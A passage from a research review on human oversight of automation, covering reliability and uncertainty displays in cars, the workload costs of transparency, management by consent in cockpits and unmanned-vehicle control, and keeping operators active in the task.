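A simple rule about when automation is reliable can work without an extra display. Seppelt and Lee cite a 2003 experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues, in which people relied on an aid more appropriately once they knew why it might make mistakes. Hopkins (2019), in *Human Automation Coordination*, describes an experiment on a driving assistant for traffic jams that worked only below 50 km/h, a limit the drivers knew. They monitored more closely when the system switched off at that speed than when it switched off for no visible reason. However, they watched the speedometer rather than the thinning traffic and took over no better, probably because they were looking down at the dashboard.

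Drivers can easily apply a rule about speed because they can read their speed off a dial, but they have to judge for themselves what counts as "heavy traffic" or "poor visibility." They also need to be told the rules beforehand. In another experiment that Hopkins reviews, drivers took over successfully when the lane markings ended or the road curved too sharply for the automatic steering, but most couldn't explain why the car had prompted them to take over. The experimenters had not told them about these limits at the start.

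### Showing cruise-control limits

Adaptive cruise control adjusts the throttle and brakes to keep a set distance from the car ahead, but its braking power is limited. Seppelt and Lee built a live display of that limit and tested it in a simulator with 24 drivers, half of whom had the display. The cruise control kept a 1.5-second gap and could use up to a third of the car's braking power.

The display showed a yellow shape on a small dashboard screen. The shape moved down as the gap to the car ahead shrank, grew taller as a collision got closer, and widened as the closing speed rose. It was a triangle when the driver was matching or gaining on the car ahead, and a trapezoid when that car was pulling away. Dashed lines marked the limits, and once the shape crossed the outer ones, the cruise control was braking as hard as it could.

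In heavy traffic, the car ahead sometimes braked harder than the cruise control could match. When this happened, drivers with the display braked more often than drivers without it. Their reaction times stayed steady as the failures became more severe, while drivers without the display reacted more slowly. All five collisions involved drivers without the display. Drivers with the display made eight of the ten interventions in traffic that came before the hardest braking.

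The collision result is less certain than it looks. Seppelt and Lee report a probability of .025, but an exact test on a split of five crashes to none gives about .06 if both groups had equal exposure. Both calculations also assume that no driver had several of the crashes.

In rain, the display made no significant difference to how drivers responded to failures. The radar lost the car ahead for up to five seconds at a time, and the cruise control sped up towards 55 mph. The shape on the display faded as the rain grew heavier and froze whenever the radar failed. Seppelt and Lee think the fading made the freezing harder to notice. Drivers also tended not to use the cruise control in the rain, apparently following their own rule rather than the display. They therefore met few failures, which made any benefit from the display hard to detect.

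Each drive could include 44 failures in 20 minutes, so the experiment is weak evidence about drivers who have had months of faultless cruise control. Seppelt and Lee (2019), in *Keeping the driver in the loop*, later compared continuous information about the automation's limits with ordinary warnings, with 48 drivers in total. Drivers with the continuous information understood the system better and more often acted before a failure became critical. A display that combined sound and vision worked best. The gain over warnings matters because they are the cheaper and more obvious alternative.

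### Uncertainty displays before a takeover

More automated cars also steer, so the driver can do something else until the car needs help. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025) reviewed experiments on how long drivers then take to resume control, and found averages from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72. A display that gets drivers to look at the road before they have to take over could help more than one that speeds up their reactions.

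In *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction* (Beller, Heesen and Vollrath, 2013), some drivers saw a schematic face with an uncertain expression when the automation was uncertain. When the automation failed, those drivers had more time left before a collision than drivers who didn't see it. They also had better situation awareness and better understood that the automation could fail, yet they trusted it more.

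*Automation Transparency*, by Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues, describes another experiment, conducted by Helldin and colleagues in 2013, that used seven bars to show how uncertain the car was. Compared with drivers without the bars, drivers who had them spent longer looking away from the road and doing other tasks, but took over faster. They had apparently learned when they could safely look away, which is how designers hope to save drivers effort.

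Kunze and colleagues' experiment gives the most detail about where people looked. In a simulator, 34 people did a visual search task on a tablet while the car drove itself along a motorway at 70 mph. Half of them also saw a stylised heartbeat on the instrument panel. It beat 50 times a minute in good visibility and 140 in the thickest fog, when the sensors were least reliable. After about 20 minutes, in thick fog, the car came upon a stopped vehicle and asked the driver to take over seven seconds before it would have crashed.

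| | Without heartbeat | With heartbeat |
|---|---|---|
| Time to first steering or pedal input | 2.36 s | 2.09 s |
| Shortest time to collision | 1.64 s | 2.77 s |
| Strongest sideways acceleration | 2.45 m/s² | 1.64 m/s² |

The difference in the first row was not significant, but the other two were. Drivers with the heartbeat display therefore seem to have handled the emergency better because they already knew what was around them. In the 40 seconds before the request, when the fog was thickest, the share of their attention on the road was 22 percentage points higher than in the clear spell just before. They also did fewer searches on the tablet. However, these drivers reported more effort and did fewer searches even when visibility was good.

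Drivers without the heartbeat display could see the fog through the windscreen, but they didn't look at the road any more often, and their trust in the car didn't fall. They had heard that the automation could fail, but apparently not that fog made failure likely. A sentence about fog in the briefing might have produced some of the same benefit without a screen to watch. An experiment could test this by telling one group that fog makes failure likely and giving another group the same information plus the heartbeat display.

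This study tested recovery more than detection, because the car alerted participants when it failed. The failure was at least rare, with only one takeover in the main drive, although participants had practised several emergency manoeuvres beforehand.

### Failures that nobody foresaw

All of these designs depend on someone knowing the weakness in advance. Kunze and colleagues could make the heartbeat change with the fog because they had already decided that fog was the problem. If the same car misread a white lorry against a bright sky, the heartbeat would stay at 50.

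The invented aid from earlier has the same problem. Suppose 12 of its 15 errors in clear weather fell in 40 cases with low sun. If nobody had recorded those cases separately, the errors might look like bad luck. The aid would be only 70% reliable in low sun, while the operator's rule gave 98%. An operator who always followed the rule would accept all 12 errors.

A display of known limits may even make people less likely to notice other limits. *In-vehicle Displays to Support Driver Anticipation of Traffic Conflicts in Automated Vehicles*, by He, Kanaan and Donmez, tested this kind of information with 48 drivers. One group's display showed what the automation could currently handle and signaled when the driver had to take over. These drivers paid less attention to signs of trouble on the road, and did less to prepare for it, than drivers who could see only whether the automation was on. They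 still kept a safer gap when they had to intervene, presumably because the signal prompted them. Another group, which also saw information about the surrounding traffic, prepared more and kept the safest gap.

With the first of these displays, drivers seem to have relied on the car to detect trouble, which works only when the car does detect it. People are also worse at catching silent failures than false alarms. In the 2019 monitoring experiment, they overlooked problems the automation had missed about two and a half times as often as they overlooked its false alarms.

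Hopkins compared failures that drivers could anticipate from the road with failures that gave no outside sign. A continuous reliability display appeared to help more than a takeover request when the failure was predictable, and both were better than nothing. But the unpredictable failures were unpredictable only to the driver. The takeover request came six seconds before the failure, which was possible because the experimenter had scheduled the failure. A real car can't give six seconds' notice of a failure its designers didn't anticipate. A harder test would make the automation fail while its display showed full reliability, and compare those drivers with others who had no display.

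Some newer work monitors the driver as well as the automation. *Ozone* (2026) describes a simulator experiment with ten drivers. Software used eye tracking to estimate what each driver had attended to, compared this with the risks around the car, and displayed the hazards the driver had missed. This could catch a lapse of attention in conditions that no rule covers, but it can't show a hazard that the software fails to recognise.

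Designers can add each newly discovered weakness to the rule, which protects later operators but not the one who discovers it. Finding weaknesses before they cause harm requires checking some cases that are supposed to be safe, which is discouraging because few of them contain errors. In the invented example, checking 75 cases in fog would turn up about 30 errors. Checking 75 in clear weather would turn up only one or two, but those are the errors that would reveal the problem with low sun.

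## What transparency costs in workload and time

Researchers have made opposite predictions about how transparent displays affect workload, and van de Merwe and colleagues set out both in their review of 17 experiments. Workload could rise because people have more information to take in, or fall because they can see directly what they would otherwise have to work out. For instance, the bar graph in the Australian vehicle task gives people one more thing to look at but saves them some arithmetic.

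A third possibility is that people do not read the added information. Their workload would then stay the same however much the designer added, so an unchanged workload score does not show that checking takes no effort. Loft and colleagues' results could fit this explanation. Greater transparency did not change workload, but people verified the advice less, and they did not spend the extra time they otherwise spent on high-risk decisions. They may have saved that time because the display gave them the information they needed, or because they had stopped looking for it.

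### Workload in the 17 experiments

Most of the experiments that measured workload found no change or a drop. These are the clearest results on each side:

| Task | What the display added | Measure | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching a robot that accompanies soldiers | Symbols for its reasons, predictions and uncertainty | Length of looks at the display | Higher |
| Supervising a robot on a track | Longer text messages | NASA-TLX | Higher |
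| Choosing between plans for unmanned vehicles | Text, charts and icons | NASA-TLX and eye tracking | Same |
| Overseeing automation that runs a whole nuclear plant | Separate displays of its activity | Operators' reports | Same |
| Running a nuclear plant with automated components | Activity shown next to each component, and spoken updates | Rated task complexity | Lower |
| Supervising several drones | The drones' capabilities and flight paths | NASA-TLX | Lower |

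The effect of transparency on workload seems to depend on the type of task. None of the experiments in which people accepted or rejected proposals found a change in workload. When people supervised automation and could step in, workload mostly fell or stayed the same. The results were less clear when people only watched. Van de Merwe and colleagues conclude that transparency can improve performance without adding workload in the first two kinds of task.

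Neither increase is strong evidence of overload. Longer looks at the robot's display could mean that people were reading it, as the designers intended. In the other experiment, the higher NASA-TLX score came mainly from the question about physical demand, and the experimenters thought people had counted the extra reading as physical work. The fuller messages also added little useful information. The robot already announced that it had seen an obstacle and was turning away, and the longer version added that it was turning "in order to avoid a collision".

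Drops in workload are just as hard to interpret. In one experiment, people flew with an automated wingman that dealt with missile threats. Their workload fell when they got a message from the wingman that it was meant to support them and correct their errors. That message might make anyone relax, but it doesn't help them notice the wingman's own errors. In another experiment, airline pilots on the ground judged an automated planner's suggestions for where to land diverted aircraft. They checked the plans less when the planner was more transparent.

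Experimenters have to measure workload and performance in the same people to tell whether lower workload comes from saved effort or skipped checks. Only five of the 17 experiments measured awareness, workload and performance together. In three of them, performance improved while awareness and workload were no worse, at least in some conditions. In another, workload was higher, with no gain in awareness or performance.

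### Ship navigators took longer to understand

A later experiment shows why time should be measured separately. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload*, Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues tested 34 ship navigators with a system designed to steer a vessel clear of collisions and groundings. The navigators interpreted the system's display in 16 traffic situations of varying complexity. The four versions of the display differed in how much they showed of the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and input data.

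Fuller displays improved situation awareness and did not raise workload. But when the display included the system's reasoning, navigators took longer to understand its decisions and planned actions.

The workload result is more convincing than many findings of no difference, because complex traffic did raise workload in the same experiment, which shows that the measure could detect a change. Complex traffic also made awareness worse overall, but transparency cancelled that effect on the navigators' comprehension. This matters because people probably need the most help when there are many ships to track.

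The display also took a lot of design work. The thesis *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control* describes observations and interviews with 11 navigators and design workshops with five. A display built without this work might have increased workload.

Workload ratings can stay the same when a task takes longer because they usually measure how hard people are working, not how long they work. Someone who rates their effort at 5 out of 10 on both a 10-second task and a 15-second task worked 50% longer on the second.

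How much the delay matters depends on the job. Suppose reading the reasoning takes an extra 15 seconds. Two ships approaching each other at a combined 30 knots would get about 230 metres closer in that time, and in open water they can usually spare that distance. The drivers in the heartbeat experiment, however, had only seven seconds between the takeover request and a crash. Van de Merwe and colleagues warn developers to be careful about showing the reasoning when time is critical.

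The navigators' task was to understand the system, so the experiment did not test whether they would have stopped it from making a wrong turn. Better comprehension should help them do that, but only if it comes soon enough for them to act.

### Less time and more to do

If a display saves people from working things out, it should help most when they are short of time. Tatasciore and Loft tested this in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure* by giving people either 25 or 12 seconds for each mission in the vehicle task. The 12-second limit probably cut into the time they needed, because students in the confidence-label experiment, who had up to 25 seconds, took 10 to 12 seconds on average to reach a correct decision.

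When people had only 12 seconds, they used the aid less accurately and reported higher workload. High transparency improved accuracy overall, so the display was still worth having, but it did not reduce the harm from time pressure.

Tatasciore, Bowden and Loft reached a similar conclusion in 2023 about people who had to do a second task at the same time without automation. As Tatasciore and colleagues summarise the result, transparency did not make up for the accuracy lost to the second task. Automation is often there to free people for other work, so a display that needs their full attention to be useful will help less on a busy shift than in a quiet laboratory.

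Tatasciore and colleagues also mention unpublished data in which people who were better at controlling their attention benefited more from transparency. This suggests that using the display takes mental capacity, even in experiments where average workload doesn't rise.

People can decide faster with a transparent display as they gain practice. In the second of the two experiments on choosing a display, people who had high transparency for their first 50 missions decided no faster than people who had low transparency. By the third block of 50, high transparency made correct decisions faster. A short experiment could therefore miss a time saving that appears once people know where to look. New operators may also get little benefit from the display while they are learning the job.

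### An Army experiment with the opposite conclusion

In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, a November 2025 report from the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues conclude that transparency raises workload and advise leaving it off during demanding flying. They present new data from 24 Army aviators, having published a separate review of earlier research in 2024.

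Each aviator did four ten-minute sessions of a computer task that loosely resembles flying. They had to put out warning lights, answer radio calls, keep a drifting circle on a target and balance the fuel in two tanks. The automation could take over any of these jobs and did them about as well as a beginner or slightly better. Software estimated the aviator's workload from what was happening on the screen. The software selected a job to automate when the estimate was too high and one to hand back when the estimate was too low.

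In the transparent sessions, an extra panel showed the workload estimate and the thresholds for switching, and gave the aviator some control over how the software made its choices. In the "opaque" sessions, aviators saw only a row of switches. Vogl and colleagues also had the software only suggest a change in half of the sessions and make the change itself in the other half.

Vogl and colleagues tested the effect on workload by combining ten measures into one analysis, and found a significant effect of transparency. But five of the ten were task performance scores. When they analysed each measure separately, only two differed reliably between the displays, and both were task performance scores. The two workload ratings, pupil size and heart rhythm did not change reliably.

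The figures below average the report's results across the two ways of switching. Vogl and colleagues reversed the task scores so that a higher number meant more workload. That reversal is undone here, so a higher score means better performance.

| | Opaque | Transparent | Reliable difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA-TLX, out of 100 | 61.4 | 61.0 | No |
| Workload rating during the task, 1 to 10 | 5.2 | 5.3 | No |
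| Increase in pupil size | 9.3% | 5.6% | No |
| Warning-light score | 65.2 | 67.5 | Yes |
| Multitasking score | 0.63 | 0.80 | Yes |
| Questions on understanding the situation | .78 | .70 | Yes |
| Questions on what would happen next | .29 | .63 | Yes |

On these figures, aviators did better at both the warning lights and multitasking with the transparent display. The report concludes that transparency made both worse, so either the results table is mislabelled or the interpretation is backwards.

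The way Vogl and colleagues combined the measures could explain the mix-up. They used principal components analysis, which condenses related measures into a smaller set of scores. The direction of these scores is arbitrary, so a high score can mean more workload or less, and the analyst has to check the original measures to tell which.

Vogl and colleagues' text also contradicts their results on situation awareness. They write that the opaque display improved both understanding and prediction, but in their results it improved understanding and did much worse on prediction.

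I would not use this experiment as evidence that transparency makes people work harder, because the ratings show no sign of extra effort and the task scores suggest the opposite. It would be just as wrong to count it as a success for transparency before someone has checked the table against the original data.

The results on switching are more consistent. Aviators who made the switches themselves correctly answered 84% of the questions about understanding, compared with 64% otherwise, and their overall workload did not change significantly. Some of the gain in correct answers may come from the questions, though, because one asked which tasks had been automated in the previous round, and that is easier to remember for someone who pressed the switches.

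Vogl and colleagues also found that people who controlled the switches spent less time looking at automated jobs, which they interpret as better-calibrated trust. The difference was reliable only for the fuel task, where the share of looking time fell from about 26% to 13%. But the automation was far from perfect, so looking at it less might equally be complacency. The experiment did not test whether people caught the automation's failures in a way that could settle the question.

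### Why the results differ

Where the information appears could explain some of the differences. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* found benefits for nuclear crews when automation worked on individual components, but not when it ran whole procedures and the crews followed it on dedicated displays. Much of the information about component automation was next to the equipment it described, while crews following whole procedures had to watch the plant and the automation in different places. But the kind of automation also changed, so the layout may not have caused the difference.

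Long text probably also slows people down, which may be why fuller displays slowed Stowers and colleagues' participants but not Mercado's. People can compare the lengths of two bars at a glance, but they have to read a paragraph to find out whether it contains anything new. The robot's longer messages show that even a few extra words can waste space if people could have guessed them.

The third factor is whether the display replaces work people would otherwise have to do. Someone choosing between two vehicles needs to compare their scores, so a graph of the scores saves a step. Someone who is only watching a robot makes no such comparison, so reading the robot's reasons is extra work. The same display could therefore lower workload in one task and raise it in another.

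Vogl and colleagues recommend showing the information only on request, but deciding whether to ask is also work. In the first of Tatasciore and colleagues' two experiments, people rated their workload higher when they could choose the display than when they couldn't, although there was no difference in the second. They also describe an experiment in which people either asked for information when they wanted it or stepped through all of it in a fixed order. Those who asked for it decided faster and were about as accurate, so choosing seems less demanding than having to read everything.

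### What would show a real saving

Many experiments average decision times over correct decisions only, which can hide how long people take to reject wrong advice. Suppose an aid is right 80% of the time, and people accept 92% of its right advice and reject 70% of its wrong advice. In 100 cases, they would make about 74 correct decisions by agreeing and 14 by disagreeing. Agreement would account for about 84% of the correct decisions, so a faster average would mostly show that people agree faster. Experimenters should report times for right and wrong advice separately, and include the cases where people accepted wrong advice.

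In *A Capacity Coefficient Method for Characterizing the Impacts of Automation Transparency*, Fallon, Blaha and colleagues propose a more direct measure of how efficiently a person processes information, called the capacity coefficient. Measures of this kind generally compare how fast people respond to several sources of information at once with the speed expected from their responses to each source alone. A slower response than expected suggests that the sources compete for the same mental capacity. Fallon and colleagues demonstrate the method with data from one participant, which can't show how much transparency usually reduces efficiency. Researchers using a speed-based measure would also need to measure accuracy, because people can respond quickly by ignoring part of what is on the screen.

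The pooled Australian experiments come closest to showing that transparency makes checking faster and easier. People decided faster and reported less workload, but made no fewer correct rejections. If they had just stopped checking, they would probably have caught fewer errors. However, the averages could combine people who used the graph to check faster with people who checked less because the graph looked convincing.

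A better test would compare people doing the task by hand, people with the aid alone, and people with the aid and a transparent display. All three groups would also do the same minor second task. The test would show that the display saves effort if the people using it rejected at least as much wrong advice as those with the aid alone, did better on the second task, and took no longer on cases where the advice was wrong. Their workload would also have to be lower than that of the people working by hand.

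Eye tracking could then show whether people had looked at the evidence against the advice, such as the rain symbol on the map, or only at the graph that supported it. If workload fell and people stopped looking at the map, the designer would have made the aid easier to agree with but not easier to check.

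## Requiring the operator's consent

Operators may not look at a display, so the other main proposal for shrinking the failure-recovery penalty is management by consent, in which the automation proposes an action and waits for the operator's approval before taking it. This differs from management by exception, in which the automation acts unless the operator stops it.

Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank placed both arrangements near the middle of a ten-level scale of automation that they published in 1978. At level 1 the person does everything unaided, and at level 10 the computer decides and acts without regard to the person. The levels in between include these:

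| Level | What the computer does | Name used here |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Suggests one course of action | Decision aid |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Management by consent |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts | Management by exception |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the person | Fully automatic action |

An AI agent that asks before it deletes a file is working at level 5, as was the most automated aid in the life-support experiment. Some users of that aid still followed its wrong diagnosis, so a confirmation step doesn't guarantee that people catch an error.

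### Billings's case for asking the pilot

In *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*, the NASA researcher Billings (1991) argued for requiring consent in aviation. Billings wanted automation to work cooperatively with people towards stated objectives, and a later National Academies report adopted this definition of human-centered automation. Pilots are responsible for the safety of the flight, so they should have authority over what the aircraft does. But they can't use that authority well if they don't know what the automation is about to do. Requiring consent should help with both problems, because pilots learn from the request what action is coming and can refuse it.

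Engineers can guarantee the pilot's authority by building the system to wait for consent, but whether the pilot is informed depends on what the pilot notices and understands.

The 1994 crash of an Airbus A300 at Nagoya shows why pilots need both. *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2001) describes how the copilot accidentally switched on a mode in which the autopilot tries to climb away from the ground. The pilots kept trying to land. They could not overpower the autopilot by pushing on the controls, and they never worked out that the mode was causing the trouble. The aircraft pitched up almost vertically, stalled and crashed, killing 264 people. The pilots could have saved the aircraft by disengaging the autopilot, but they needed to understand the problem to know that.

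### What pilots prefer

Pilots mostly share Billings's view. Olson and Sarter (2000), in *Automation Management Strategies*, surveyed 206 airline pilots and found a strong preference for management by consent, most often because it kept them in control. Their preferences shifted towards management by exception when time was short, workload was high or the task was less critical. However, a busy pilot is also more likely to miss an unwanted action before the time to veto it runs out. Of the pilots surveyed, 78.2% reported that their automation had surprised them at some time.

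A small NASA experiment suggests that pilots don't put a very high value on the right to refuse an automated proposal when that is all they have. In *Pilot Confidence with ATC Automation using Cockpit Situation Display Tools*, Ligda, Johnson and colleagues asked 12 pilots about automation that detects conflicts between aircraft and proposes new routes. The pilot would have the final say in all four versions of the system, but the versions differed in whether a controller had already reviewed the route and whether the pilot had a cockpit display for checking it against the surrounding traffic.

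| | Pilots who were comfortable with it |
|---|---|
| Controller's review and cockpit display | 11 of 12 |
| Controller's review only | 8 of 12 |
| Cockpit display only | 5 of 12 |
| Neither | 2 of 12 |

The last version gives the pilot authority but almost no information, and only two pilots were comfortable with it. These are the pilots' opinions, though. The automation made no prediction errors, so the experiment could not show whether the pilots would have caught a dangerous route.

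### Thirty pilots and eight descents

In *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, Olson and Sarter (2001) tested whether pilots who must consent to a proposal notice what is wrong with it. Thirty Boeing 757 pilots each flew eight descents. During each descent, they received a series of clearances (instructions from air traffic control) as on-screen messages sent over a data link, and decided whether to let the aircraft's automated systems carry them out. Each descent contained a different conflict that gave the pilot grounds to refuse or intervene.

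Some conflicts were in the clearance itself, and others arose from the way the automation carried it out. Olson and Sarter (1999), in *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems*, call these goal conflicts and implementation conflicts, and divide them further:

| Conflict | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inappropriate goal | The clearance clashes with a regulation or another constraint on the flight | A speed above the legal limit for that altitude (invented) |
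| Impossible goal | The clearance doesn't fit the aircraft's current state | "Descend" to an altitude above the aircraft |
| Automation does less than expected | It carries out only part of the clearance | It sets the new altitude but not the new speed (invented) |
| Automation does more than expected | It also changes something else | A change of runway deletes the altitude restrictions for the descent |

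An implementation conflict can also mean that the automation does the right task in an unexpected or undesirable way.

The pilots often missed the conflicts, so they did not refuse or stop actions that they could have refused. Time pressure made them miss more. They did particularly badly with implementation conflicts, and were most likely to miss those in which the automation did more than they expected. Olson and Sarter attribute these misses to poor feedback from the automation and the pilots' difficulty in predicting what it would do.

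The experiment also compared text with graphic displays of the clearances. Nearly a quarter of the pilots who opened a page with the information needed to detect an error still missed the error, which Olson attributes to a cluttered layout full of similar-looking numbers. Many people in the life-support experiment made the same kind of mistake.

More experience did not always help pilots notice the automation's inappropriate behaviour. Those least likely to notice it had between 600 and 1,500 hours on their current aircraft. Olson suggests that they had forgotten some of their initial training but had not yet seen enough to know what to expect.

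*Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems* (Olson, 1999), a dissertation that appears to cover the same experiment, reports that high trust in controllers and low trust in the automation both contributed to poor detection. It makes sense that pilots check less when they trust the controllers. The link with low trust in the automation is odd, because the usual account of complacency predicts the opposite. Perhaps the pilots who distrusted the automation also understood it less and so knew less about what to look for.

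All the pilots worked under management by consent, so the experiment can't show whether they would have missed more under management by exception. But it refutes the assumption that a pilot who has approved an action must understand it.

### When the automation does more than the pilot approved

The runway example shows how an informed and conscientious pilot can approve a change and still get an unwanted result:

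1. A controller moves the landing to a parallel runway.
2. The pilot selects the new runway in the flight computer.
3. The computer changes the runway and also deletes the altitude restrictions for the descent. Its designers assumed that a new runway usually means landing from the opposite direction, which needs a new descent path.
4. The pilot checks that the runway has changed, and it has.
5. The aircraft misses an altitude restriction that the controller still expects it to meet.

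Olson explains that pilots of highly automated aircraft tend to check the readings they expect to change and no longer scan all the instruments. A pilot has a fair chance of noticing when the automation does too little, because one of those readings will be wrong. If it does too much, all of those readings will be right, because the extra change affects something the pilot had no reason to check.

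The pilot in this example agreed to a runway, not to losing the altitude restrictions. A better consent request would list every change, including deletions, so the pilot could see "also removes three altitude restrictions" before approving. Designers could provide that here because the software is designed to delete the restrictions, but they could not list an effect that they had not foreseen and the software did not predict.

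In one version of the data link, the system loaded clearances into the computer automatically. Pilots who used this version knew less about the aircraft's current state and were less likely to notice a clearance to "descend" to an altitude above them. When the aircraft unexpectedly climbed, some intervened late or began troubleshooting an autopilot they presumed was faulty. Entering the altitude by hand gives a pilot an extra chance to compare it with the current one, which is one reason some designers have operators do part of the task instead of only approving it.

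### Consent compared with the alternatives

Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002) compared management by consent with manual control and management by exception, which the pilot experiment had not done. Participants controlled several simulated unmanned aircraft in a search for targets. The experiment also varied the decision aid's accuracy. Management by consent had clear performance advantages over both alternatives.

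People did better under management by consent than under management by exception. Correct actions go ahead by default under exception, so more frequent agreement alone can't explain the advantage. People may have stopped more wrong actions, or they may have followed the mission better because they had approved each step. A measure of overall performance can't distinguish between these explanations.

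*Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) reports that pilots who kept control over weapon release responded faster on a monitoring task than pilots with full automation. The pilots had to track, monitor and attack targets in a simulation, and only the attacking was ever automated. In one condition, the computer found the target, identified it and released the weapon. In another, the computer did the first two steps and the pilot controlled the release. Pilots who kept that control may have stayed more alert, though faster monitoring doesn't show that they would have refused to fire at the wrong target.

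In *Should We Just Let the Machines Do It?* (2022), Tatasciore and colleagues directly tested an automation failure in a submarine task. Participants tracked nearby vessels, classified them, marked the point at which each would come closest and dived when necessary. One group had no automation, a second had automation that recommended how to classify each vessel, and a third had automation that classified the vessels itself. Late in the task, the automation gave the second group wrong advice and acted wrongly for the third.

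People whose automation acted were less likely to detect the failure than people whose automation only made recommendations. Immediately after the failure, they also classified vessels less accurately than people who had worked without automation throughout. This is good evidence for leaving the action to the person, because the failure came after a long run of correct output.

Recommendations lowered workload and improved classification compared with no automation, but people who received them did worse on the parts of the job that weren't automated. People whose automation acted instead of recommending also had lower workload, and did no worse on those parts. A designer choosing between the two would have to decide whether catching more failures was worth poorer performance on the work that wasn't automated.

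In the experiment, the group whose automation acted tended to miss the failure, even though it had no measurable loss of situation awareness compared with the group that had no automation. This result also complicates the idea that people miss failures because they lose awareness of the situation. People can apparently know what is going on around them without checking what the automation has just done.

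The recommendation condition only roughly matches consent, because people who get advice have to act on it rather than just approve it. Choosing a classification probably takes more thought than pressing "accept". There was no such difference between the aids in the life-support experiment, perhaps because none of them acted without confirmation.

### How often to ask

*The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling* (Cummings, Clare and Hart, 2010) reports an experiment on the drawbacks of asking for consent frequently. One person supervised a team of unmanned vehicles that searched for targets, tracked them and destroyed hostile ones. A planning program could produce a new schedule within seconds. When a new schedule scored higher than the current one, a button lit up green and a tone sounded. The operator could accept the new schedule, reject it or try to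 modify it.

The prompts came every 30, 45 or 120 seconds, and more frequent prompts raised workload and worsened performance. *Assessing operator strategies for real-time replanning of multiple unmanned vehicles* (Clare, Maere and Cummings, 2012) reports that about 35% of the participants said the planner frustrated them, and at least a third ignored the timing of the prompts. Those who worked with the planner performed better and had lower workload than those who ignored its requests. People with video game experience were also more likely to work with the planner, so some of the advantage may have come from skill at this kind of task.

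Ignoring a request was fairly safe in this system, because the vehicles kept following the last approved plan and could swap tasks among themselves. In a system that stops and waits, an unanswered request would delay the work, and operators would be under more pressure to approve it quickly.

In a second experiment, Clare and colleagues gave 29 people a dial to set the interval between prompts from one second to six minutes, or to turn the prompts off. People used the dial in 54 of 87 sessions and kept their workload moderate. But the starting value strongly influenced the interval. When the prompts began 30 or 45 seconds apart, the median interval over the session stayed at that value, and when they began 120 seconds apart, it was about 93 seconds. Sessions that started with more frequent prompts also ended with worse results. Designers therefore can't assume that operators will correct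 a badly chosen default.

The second experiment measured results such as area searched and number of targets found. It does not show whether people who received more prompts let through more bad plans, though having less time for each plan would make that likely.

### Three conditions for stopping a wrong action

An operator who answers every request will stop a wrong action only by looking at the proposal, recognising the error and then refusing. The chance of stopping it is therefore three chances multiplied together:

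P(stop) = P(look) × P(recognise, having looked) × P(refuse, having recognised)

Suppose the operator examines 80% of wrong proposals, recognises the error in 70% of those and refuses 90% of the ones recognised as wrong. The operator then stops about half of the wrong actions (.80 × .70 × .90 = .504) and approves the rest. If all three rates were 90%, 27% of the wrong actions would still get through. If time pressure lowered each of the original rates by 20 percentage points, the operator would stop only 21%.

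The table lists what designers could do to raise each chance. The third column gives the share of wrong actions that would be stopped if that chance rose to 100% and the other two stayed the same.

| The operator must | Starting chance | Stopped if perfected | What could raise the chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look at the proposal | 80% | 63% | Fewer requests, a confidence display, or a rule about where the automation is weak |
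| Recognise the error | 70% | 72% | Raw data to check against, the automation's reasoning and predicted outcomes, or a list of side effects |
| Refuse the action | 90% | 56% | A ready alternative, an easy way to change the proposal, or more time |

None of these improvements is enough alone. A design can also make operators more likely to examine a wrong proposal but less likely to recognize the error. If an attractive explanation leads operators to look at 95% of wrong proposals, but repeats the automation's mistake and so cuts recognition to 50%, they would stop 43% of the wrong actions, which is worse than before. Similarly, if a display of high confidence leads operators to examine only half of the proposals that carry it, they will stop about 32% of the confident errors.

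People who know that an action is wrong may still not reject it, because they don't always know what to do instead. Olson and Sarter found in an earlier survey that more than 75% of the problems pilots reported in overriding automation came from reprogramming it rather than taking over by hand. Time also matters. Pilots in Ligda and colleagues' experiment had 90 seconds to deal with each conflict, and nine of the 12 wanted longer for some of them. One said, "I just went with the first one that worked."

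Requiring consent also uses up some of the effort automation saves. Suppose an aid makes 1,000 proposals, ten of them wrong, and each takes five seconds to approve. An operator who stops half of the wrong ones spends 83 minutes on approvals and prevents five errors, or about 17 minutes per error. If a rule could pick out 200 riskier proposals that included eight of the errors, and consent were required only for those, the operator would stop about four errors, at roughly four minutes per error. The other two errors would go ahead without a request, and whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm they could do.

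Adding a second approver helps less when the two approvers' checks aren't independent. If each person stops half of the wrong actions, two people who check independently should stop three quarters. But Olson notes that a second crew member who confirms the first one's inputs catches relatively few errors, because both pilots have much the same view of the situation and the automation. A controller or dispatcher may be a better second check, because they have information that the pilots don't.

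## Keeping the operator active in the task

Someone who approves a proposal judges an answer that the automation has already worked out. Designers can instead leave part of the problem for the person to solve. An air traffic controller might identify aircraft that will come too close to each other while automation works out how to separate them, or the other way round. Some AI assistants similarly make users give their own answer before they see the AI's advice.

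In *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, Kaber and Endsley (1997) class accepting or rejecting a computer's actions as a passive role, close to monitoring, because the operator mostly scans information. They take direct control to mean planning, choosing and carrying out actions. If they are right, an operator who only gives consent is nearly as far out of the loop as one who watches an autopilot.

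### From remembering words to recovering from failures

The argument for keeping people active rests on the generation effect, which psychologists know mainly from memory experiments. In a typical experiment, some people read word pairs such as "hot–cold", while others see "hot–c___" and supply the second word. People who supply the words remember more of them later.

Applied to automation, the argument runs like this:

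1. To produce an answer, operators have to find the facts it depends on, such as which aircraft is flying above.
2. They remember and understand those facts better because they found and used them.
3. When the automation fails, they already have a good picture of the situation.
4. They therefore notice the failure sooner or recover from it faster.

The memory experiments support only the second step, and they mostly use material that stays the same. Air traffic moves, so a controller who clearly remembers an aircraft's altitude from two minutes ago may be wrong about where it is now. The last step also fails if the error is in a part of the task that the operator did not do.

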